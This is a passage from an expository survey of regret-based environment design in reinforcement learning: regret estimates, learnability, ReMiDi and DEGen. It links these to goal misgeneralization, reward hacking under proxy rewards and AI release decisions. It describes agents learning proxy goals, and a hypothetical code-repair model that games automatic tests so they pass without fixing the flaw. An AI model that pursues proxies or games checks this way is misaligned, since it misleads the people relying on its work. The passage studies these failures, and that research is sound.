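Both can miss the levels that matter most. Suppose an agent has never solved the 50-step corridor and forecasts a return of 0.05 there. Its best return so far is 0, so MaxMC estimates the regret as −0.05, while the true regret is 0.55. In an open room that the agent has mastered with a return of 0.91, a slightly low forecast of 0.80 gives an estimate of 0.11. The program therefore keeps the room and discards the corridor.

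Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found that this happens in practice. They took 2,500 levels from a robot-navigation simulator, spread evenly across agent success rates from 0% to 100%. MaxMC rose slightly with the success rate, whereas an estimate of regret should fall. The levels that replay and ACCEL stored during training were ones the agents could already solve 84% to 97% of the time, so much of the training was practice on tasks they had mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that poor forecasts are the cause, since a robot that sees only its immediate surroundings cannot predict its return well.

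They also tested whether the principle was at fault. In the navigation task, they told the program exactly which levels were solvable and had it choose the solvable levels the agent failed most often, which is close to choosing by true regret. This worked as well as the best method they tried. Without the restriction to solvable levels, the method did poorly because the program chose impossible ones. This suggests that the estimates were the main problem, at least in that task.

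Since perfect knowledge is rarely available, Rutherford and colleagues propose choosing levels by learnability, defined as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level. Learnability is highest when the agent succeeds half the time and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. The levels they selected had an average success rate of 59%. To compare methods, they tested each agent on 10,000 random solvable levels, then retested it on those where it did worst. Agents trained by learnability did best on these levels, though in the single-robot task the methods performed about equally over all levels. Unlike minimax regret, learnability has no theoretical limit on the worst case.

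### Better estimates and generators in 2026

Mead and colleagues return to regret with an estimate called Maximised Negative Advantage. Suppose that at some point in an attempt, the agent has collected reward r and forecasts a further return V. If the forecast is right and chance plays no part in the level, the agent could have achieved r + V by following its usual policy from there. The highest value of r + V at any point in the attempt is therefore a lower bound on the best possible return:

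best possible return ≥ maxₜ (rₜ + Vₜ)

The estimate subtracts what the agent achieved, or what it forecast a few steps later, from its earlier forecast, and averages the differences over the attempt. Suppose an agent picks up a key and forecasts a return of 0.6, but then gets lost and earns nothing. The new estimate counts this shortfall as 0.6, while PVL counts it as 0.

An impossible level can appear to have high regret if the agent is too optimistic, so Mead and colleagues give a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved. This rule also excludes solvable levels that the agent has not yet solved, such as the corridor in the earlier example.

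The other change is to the generator. In PAIRED, the adversary builds a whole level and then gets a single score, with no indication of which of its 50 walls affected it. Dynamic Environment Generation (DEGen) fills in each part of the level only when the agent is about to see it, so the generator gets feedback throughout the attempt and never has to learn from squares that had no effect.

Mead and colleagues tested these methods on mazes in which a locked door blocks the way and the agent must first find a key. Random levels rarely require the key, because the agent can usually walk around the door. PAIRED did very badly on the locked-door mazes. Its antagonist trains on the same levels as the protagonist, so neither learns to use the key, and the adversary measures no gap in their performance.

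The table gives the share of test levels that agents solved, averaged over eight training runs. The sizes refer to the training levels. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto marked squares.

| Training method | Ordinary mazes | Key mazes, 13 × 13 | Key mazes, 21 × 21 | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 76% | 52% | – | 0% |
| Learnability | 88% | 68% | – | 2% |
| Replay with MaxMC | 83% | 29% | – | 36% |
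| ACCEL with MaxMC | 86% | 72% | – | **51%** |
| Replay with the new estimate | 92% | 84% | 43% | 36% |
| ACCEL with the new estimate | 91% | 90% | 31% | 21% |
| DEGen with the new estimate | **96%** | **93%** | **80%** | 49% |

Changing only the estimate raises replay's solve rate from 29% to 84% on the smaller key mazes, so a poor estimate can greatly reduce performance. DEGen's advantage appears mainly at the largest size. On 17-by-17 levels, it solved 78% and replay with the new estimate solved 77%.

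Sokoban is an exception, with ACCEL and the older MaxMC slightly ahead. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, and many of the rest are already hard, so finding the hardest ones may be less important. ACCEL can also adjust the difficulty smoothly by adding or removing one box at a time.

DEGen took about 26 hours per run, compared with about six or seven for ACCEL and replay. Mead and colleagues compared the methods after equal numbers of training updates, so replay might have narrowed the gap if given equal computing time. DEGen also requires knowing exactly which simulator parameters affect what the agent sees next. This is easy to determine in a grid of squares but much harder for a robot in a real building.

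### Levels whose regret cannot fall

Even a perfect estimate would leave a problem that *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) calls regret stagnation. Its example is a T-shaped corridor with the goal at the end of either the left or the right arm. The agent cannot see which arm has the goal. It earns +1 for choosing the correct arm and −1 for choosing the other.

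If the agent turns left with probability q, its average return is 2q − 1 when the goal is on the left and 1 − 2q when it is on the right. The best possible return on either level is 1, so the regrets are 2(1 − q) and 2q. The larger regret is smallest at q = 0.5, where both equal 1, so no further training can bring it below 1. The same calculation applies to releasing a system to part of a population. Here, the agent splits its attempts between two arms because it cannot know which is better.

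The example can be extended with ordinary mazes, where the agent earns 0.9 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. Its regret on these mazes is at most 0.9, so an adversary that maximizes regret keeps choosing T-mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn, and never chooses the ordinary mazes, where the agent could improve. An agent that solves every ordinary maze and one that solves none both have a maximum regret of 1, so minimax regret ranks them equally, as it did full release and the clumsier version of the developer's system.

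The repair that Beukman and colleagues propose, called ReMiDi, applies minimax regret repeatedly:

1. Train the agent on the highest-regret levels until it stops improving. Here it learns to guess at the T-junction.
2. Fix the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise on those levels.
3. Remove those levels and train on the highest-regret levels that remain, changing only the agent's behaviour in other situations. Here it learns to solve ordinary mazes.
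4. Repeat until no levels remain.

In theory, the agent's regret on the earlier levels stays the same and its largest regret on the others cannot rise, so the result still satisfies minimax regret. The agent may not do as well as it could on the remaining levels, because some of them may begin just like an earlier level, where its behaviour is fixed.

In one experiment, an agent has to pull the right one of 64 levers. On some levels it can see the answer, and it earns +1 for a right pull and −1 for a wrong one. On others the answer is hidden, and the rewards and penalties are ten times as large. Guessing on a hidden level has a regret of about 19.7, while the regret on a visible level is at most 2, so replay based on true regret trained the agent almost entirely on hidden levels. The agent guessed as well as possible on those, succeeding one time in 64, but failed on levels where it could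 see the answer. The ReMiDi agent guessed equally well on the hidden levels and always succeeded on the visible ones.

Results were similar with simulated robots that sometimes had to guess an arbitrary action instead of walking. When researchers tested them only on walking, a four-legged robot averaged a return of −50 after training with replay and 257 after training with ReMiDi. A two-legged walker averaged 126 and 344, respectively.

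Beukman and colleagues designed these tasks to cause the problem, and they acknowledge that it has done little harm on standard benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy can often do well on every level. Another is that poor estimates of regret do not consistently identify the hopeless levels, so better estimates could make stagnation more common. ReMiDi also requires knowing which situations can arise on which levels, and researchers can rarely work that out in a complicated simulator.

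Minimax regret also ignores how often each level occurs in use. If the goal of a real T-maze were on the left nine times in ten, always turning left would succeed 90% of the time, and guessing would succeed only 50%. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* corrects for this by using the true frequencies for whatever the agent cannot observe, while the program still chooses the other features of the level. This helps only when someone knows those frequencies.

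Choosing levels by learnability does not avoid stagnation either. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the measures compare as follows:

| Level | Success rate | True regret | Learnability | Can the agent improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable, but never yet solved | 0% | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Impossible | 0% | 0 | 0 | No |
| Partly learned | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Pure guess between two arms | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | No |
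| Mastered | 100% | 0 | 0 | No |

Neither measure distinguishes a partly learned level from one whose outcome is random. This matters for newer systems that select levels by learnability. In one such system, DiCode, a language model writes each new level as code after reading a record of what the agent can and cannot do. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, tested it on Craftax, a large survival game. Agents reached an average return of 48.55, compared with 41.59 for the best alternative, and in 15% of attempts they defeated an advanced enemy that no agent trained by other methods defeated. When the language model was not given the agent's record, the average return fell to 41.12.

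DiCode trains an agent to do well in one known game, which takes up a fifth of the training, rather than to minimize worst-case regret over all levels. Mitsides and colleagues note that levels whose outcome depends on chance can stay near a 50% success rate indefinitely, so DiCode keeps choosing them. They suggest also measuring how fast the success rate is changing. That rate of change would be zero for a coin toss, but also for a solvable level on which the agent has never succeeded, so DiCode would still need another way to find levels just beyond the agent's reach.

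## What regret-based training shows about deployment

An agent trained by minimax regret may cope better in mazes it has never seen, but a developer deciding whether to release it also needs to know which goal it will pursue there. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An agent with this fault might still avoid obstacles competently but navigate to the wrong place.

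Suppose a mouse learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. Going to the cheese and going to the corner then earn almost the same reward in training. Going to the corner is a proxy goal, which leads to the right behaviour in most training levels but not in some new ones.

### Levels that separate the true goal from a proxy

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* classifies levels by whether they can reveal the difference between the proxy goal and the true goal. A level does not separate the goals if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. It separates them by C if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best true return by more than C. A maze with the cheese in the corner does not separate the goals, but one with the cheese elsewhere usually does, unless walls make the cheese unreachable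 and every policy earns nothing.

In practice, training stops when an agent is good enough, even if it isn't perfect. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and training stops once the agent's average return is within ε of the best possible. Let α be the share of training levels that distinguish the true goal from the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α is no larger than ε, a policy that follows the proxy on every level can meet this stopping condition.

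Suppose 1% of training levels separate the goals and training stops within 0.02 of the best return. A mouse that always heads for the corner loses nothing on 99% of the levels and at most 1 on each of the others. Its average loss is at most 0.01, so it passes. If 90% of the levels after deployment separate the goals by 0.5, the same mouse could lose more than 0.45 on average. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and whether it does depends on which passing policy the agent learns.

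The second theorem concerns minimax regret. In these mazes the agent can see the whole level, so one policy can be the best on every level, with a largest regret of 0. An agent whose largest regret is within 0.02 of that minimum has a regret of at most 0.02 on every level, and therefore on any mixture of levels it meets after deployment. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret above 0.5 on some levels, so it can't be that close to the minimum, however rare those levels are in training.

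The theorem still gives a guarantee when the adversary is imperfect. If the adversary always finds levels whose regret is within 0.03 of the largest, the guarantee weakens from 0.02 to 0.05. The converse also holds, so an agent that comes within 0.02 of the best return on every possible mixture of levels must be within 0.02 of minimax regret. Only agents of this kind are safe against every change in the levels, though other training methods might also find them.

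### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three simulated worlds, each a maze of 13 by 13 squares. They varied the share of separating levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, then tested the agents on levels that mostly separate the goals. They compared training on random levels with two regret-based methods: robust replay, which stores high-regret levels, and ACCEL, which also edits them. They tried each regret-based method with exact regret, computed by solving the maze, and with an estimate based on the best return any earlier attempt had achieved on the level.

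| World | Proxy goal | Share of separating levels that random training needed | Regret-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the corner | About 10% | Every version succeeded at 1%, and some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the dish | About 1% | Succeeded at some lower shares |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys | About 10% | ACCEL succeeded at every share with exact regret, but did worse than random levels with estimated regret |

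The agents that failed could still navigate. They did well on ordinary levels and reliably reached the corner or the dish on the separating levels, so they failed because they had learned the wrong goal.

In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Ordinary levels have three keys and ten chests, so it makes sense to collect every key. Separating levels have ten keys and three chests, so a mouse that keeps collecting keys wastes time. A mouse seldom opens all three chests by chance, so the regret estimate is too low on these levels. If it has never opened more than one and now opens one on average, the estimated regret is 0, although the true regret is about 2. As with the unsolved corridor, the program passes over the levels from which the agent would have learned most. ACCEL suffered more from this error than replay did, apparently because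 it was freer to follow the misleading estimates.

More training on random levels helped only a little. In Cheese on a Dish, when separating levels made up 0.1% of training, agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million steps. When the share was lower, agents trained for 1.5 billion steps still did worse than those trained with most regret-based methods for 200 million.

Regret-based methods also need a way to reach the separating levels. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could move walls but not the cheese, so it could copy separating levels but not create them. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues let the edits move the cheese anywhere, ACCEL succeeded even when the original training set had no separating levels. Some agents that did well on average still failed when the cheese was in certain positions.

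Maximin training did not help. Its adversary, which minimised the agent's return, filled about 80% of its store with unsolvable mazes under most training conditions in Cheese in the Corner, and the agents performed badly even on ordinary levels.

Which proxy an agent learns depends partly on what it notices. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers made the dish more prominent by repeating its position six times in the agent's input. When the position appeared only once, even random training was fairly robust. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied agents' preferences for different features more systematically. It trained 108 agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze, most of them on one shape and then another. Each agent then chose between objects in 276 pairs, which included colours and shapes it had never seen.

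The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. Scores fitted to each agent's choices between some pairs of objects correctly predicted which object it would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, agents still partly favoured features of the first goal after training on the second, and reversing the order of the two stages could change the result considerably. A developer might use such findings to guess which proxies a system has learned and write tests that separate them from the intended goal. Regret-based training doesn't require a correct guess, because high regret identifies a level that separates the proxy from the goal, whatever the proxy is.

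### Levels and states, agents and release plans

The same mathematics applies to training an agent and choosing a deployment policy, so most of the parts correspond:

| Training an agent | Choosing a deployment policy | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Level | State | A program can run a level thousands of times, but a release happens in one state |
| The agent's policy | A release plan with triggers | The agent often sees the level, while the developer sees signposts that may lag |
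| Return | Payoff | Code calculates the return, while people estimate the payoff and may dispute it |
| Adversary | Stress tests | The adversary's discoveries change the agent automatically, while somebody has to act on a failed test |

An agent's policy corresponds to a whole release plan, because both specify what to do after each possible observation. "Withdraw access if break-ins rise by 10%" is the same sort of instruction as "turn left at the wall". Either instruction works only if the observation distinguishes between situations that call for different actions.

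The adversary resembles the search for failures in robust decision making, especially the check where Robalino and Lempert had a computer look for cases that would overturn their conclusion. Testers could also use regret to choose stress tests. If they look for a model's lowest scores, they will find tasks that no system could do. Looking for high regret would lead them to ignore a flaw that no available tool could find and report one that last year's model found and the new one missed.

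The first theorem also suggests that pilots can miss rare failures. Suppose a model repairs software, and its proxy goal is to make the automatic tests pass. If those tests miss the flaw in 1% of tasks, a model that pursues only that goal could still get the other 99% right. It would probably pass a pilot that used randomly chosen tasks and a pass mark of 98%, and a larger pilot would make passing more likely. Testers should search for tasks where a model can pass the tests without repairing the flaw, and report the results on those separately.

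### The T-maze as a release decision

The comparison is exact for the T-maze, where the agent has to guess which arm leads to the goal, just as a planner has to choose without being able to tell two states apart. A wrong turn gives a reward of −1 instead of +1, a regret of 2 in either state. With M(A) and M(B) both equal to 2, Manski's formula for the share of a population that should receive option B gives 2/(2 + 2), or one half. The largest regret is then (2 × 2)/(2 + 2) = 1, which is the regret that Beukman and colleagues found no amount of training could remove. The developer's stakes are 40 and 60 instead of 2 and 2, so the share is 60% and the remaining regret is 24.

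If the agent or the developer must commit to one option without splitting or tossing a coin, the largest regret rises to the smaller of the two stakes, as *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows. The smaller stake is 2 in the T-maze and 40 for the developer. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) gives the corresponding rule, which is to choose the option whose minimax-regret share is at least half. The release share is 60%, so the developer releases to everybody, while in the T-maze the two arms tie.

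The adversary's side of the game has a counterpart too. At equilibrium, a regret-maximising adversary presents each T-maze half of the time, because the agent would exploit any other mixture. Against the developer, it would make the system beneficial with the probability p at which release and withholding have the same expected regret:

40(1 − p) = 60p, so p = 0.4

The expected regret is then 24 for both options. The adversary's 0.4 probability of benefit depends on the payoffs and is not a forecast. If the harm were −80 instead of −40, the adversary would make the system beneficial 57% of the time, without any new evidence that benefit is more likely. A developer who reported the adversary's mixture as the probability of benefit would be treating the payoffs as evidence about whether the system is beneficial.

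The link also shows why the second theorem gives a developer little reassurance. It guarantees nearly the best return because the agent can see the level, so one policy can be best on every level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend the theorem to agents that cannot see everything, but the guarantee then weakens by the lowest worst-case regret any policy can achieve across all levels, minus the lowest average regret any policy can achieve on the levels met in deployment. Suppose an agent trains on T-mazes and ordinary mazes but meets only ordinary mazes in deployment. The difference is then 1 − 0 = 1, which is more than the 0.9 an agent can earn there, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

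If the system turns out to be beneficial, the developer's release to 60% of people yields 36 instead of 60. The difference of 24 is exactly the shortfall the extended theorem allows. More computing power could not reduce it, but evidence that revealed before the release whether the system was beneficial or harmful could reduce it to 0, as a sign at the junction would for the agent.

The remaining regret is easier to accept in training because the agent gets many trials. An agent that guesses in 1,000 T-mazes will choose the correct turn in about 500, but a developer makes a worldwide release only once. Giving only part of the population access can substitute for repeated trials, but only where harm is proportional to access.

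### A reward that may be wrong

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, says that comparing policies requires a definition of social welfare, a set of feasible actions, and knowledge of what the actions would do. A training set-up supplies all three, as a reward function, a set of moves and a simulator. A developer can list the possible release policies but may lack a definition of social welfare and knowledge of what each policy would do. Manski calls extending findings to new settings on untenable assumptions "wishful extrapolation". Treating success in a simulator as evidence about attackers, rivals and hospitals would be wishful extrapolation unless somebody had shown that the simulator represents them well.

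Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the designer can train on separating levels once the adversary has found them, and that the reward there is correct. They acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases. If so, regret-based training could do more harm than random training. Suppose a programming error rewards the mouse for reaching the corner in 1% of levels, all of which have the cheese somewhere else. A mouse that always goes to the cheese loses at most 0.01 on average under the faulty reward function, so random training could still produce it. The adversary would find high regret on the faulty levels and repeat them until the mouse learned to go to the corner there.

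Uncertainty about whether a release helps or harms is often uncertainty about how to value its outcomes. Suppose officials agree that a release would bring medical research worth 50 and fraud worth 30. Officials who count both equally value the release at 50 − 30 = +20, while those who count harm to fraud victims three times as heavily value it at 50 − 90 = −40. A designer must choose one of these weights before training starts. The adversary can then search every level for high regret, but searching cannot determine which weight is right.

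One response is to train against a range of possible rewards. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the designer has a proxy reward and a reference policy, which is an existing way of behaving. Over the situations the reference policy encounters, the proxy has a known correlation r with the true reward. Their method then looks for the agent that does best under the worst reward consistent with that correlation. They prove that the agent's true improvement over the reference policy is at least

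r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

where g is its improvement on the proxy and χ² measures how far its behaviour departs from the reference policy's. Improvements are in standard deviations of the reward under the reference policy. With r = 0.6 and g = 2, the guaranteed improvement is 1.2 − 0.8 = +0.4 if χ² is 5. If χ² is 13, it is 1.2 − 2.4 = −1.2, so the agent might do worse than the reference policy despite the same gain on the proxy.

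In five test environments, agents trained this way had better worst-case results than agents trained by an earlier method that also discourages departures from the reference policy. But this is a maximin method, and its guarantee covers only behaviour the reference policy sometimes shows. If an agent does something the reference policy never does, nothing limits how bad the true reward could be. A release that gives people a new capability leads them to do things that have no record, so a developer who applied the same reasoning strictly would keep the status quo. The method is better suited to cautious improvements of a system already in use.

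### Better than no agent at all

Even with a correct reward, a low regret does not show that an agent does more good than harm. Regret compares the agent with the best possible agent, whereas a release decision compares it with the alternative to release. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, make this criticism of much of the theoretical work on AI alignment, and mention the experiments on goal misgeneralization as an example of measuring performance by regret. With invented numbers:

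| | Best possible agent | Trained agent | No agent | Regret | Gain over no agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 100 | 90 | 95 | 10 | −5 |
| Second hospital | 100 | 60 | 20 | 40 | +40 |

The agent with the lower regret does harm, while the other does a great deal of good. The developer avoids mistaking low regret for benefit by including withholding as an option in a payoff table.

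Marklund and colleagues propose two reference points instead of the best agent. Baseline value is the value of the outcome if nobody deploys an agent, and anything below it is detrimental. Orthogonal value is the value of a future unrelated to what people want. In their example, a player has spent a long time constructing a city in the building game Minecraft. A world of randomly chosen blocks would almost certainly contain nothing the player had built, but it would also be unlikely to contain anything the player especially hates. Performance is catastrophic to degree η if it falls at least a fraction η of the way from baseline value down to orthogonal value.

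This scale separates ordinary harm from catastrophe. If withholding is worth 0 and losing most of what people have built is worth −3,000, a harmful release at −40 is worse than withholding but only about 1.3% of the way to catastrophe.

The definitions still require probabilities, because Marklund and colleagues measure performance as an average over the designer's beliefs about the world and what people want. The advisers who put p at 0.7 and those who put it at 0.2 could adopt the same definition of detrimental performance and still disagree about whether full release meets it.

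Regret-based training can still improve the release option. Suppose it makes the developer's system less likely to pursue a wrong goal, reducing the loss in the harmful state from 40 to 30. The remaining harm comes from criminals, because an agent that faithfully pursues its user's goal will also pursue theirs. Release is now worth +60 or −30, and the minimax-regret share rises from 60% to 67%. But the advisers at 0.7 expect +33 from full release and those at 0.2 expect −12, so they still recommend opposite decisions.
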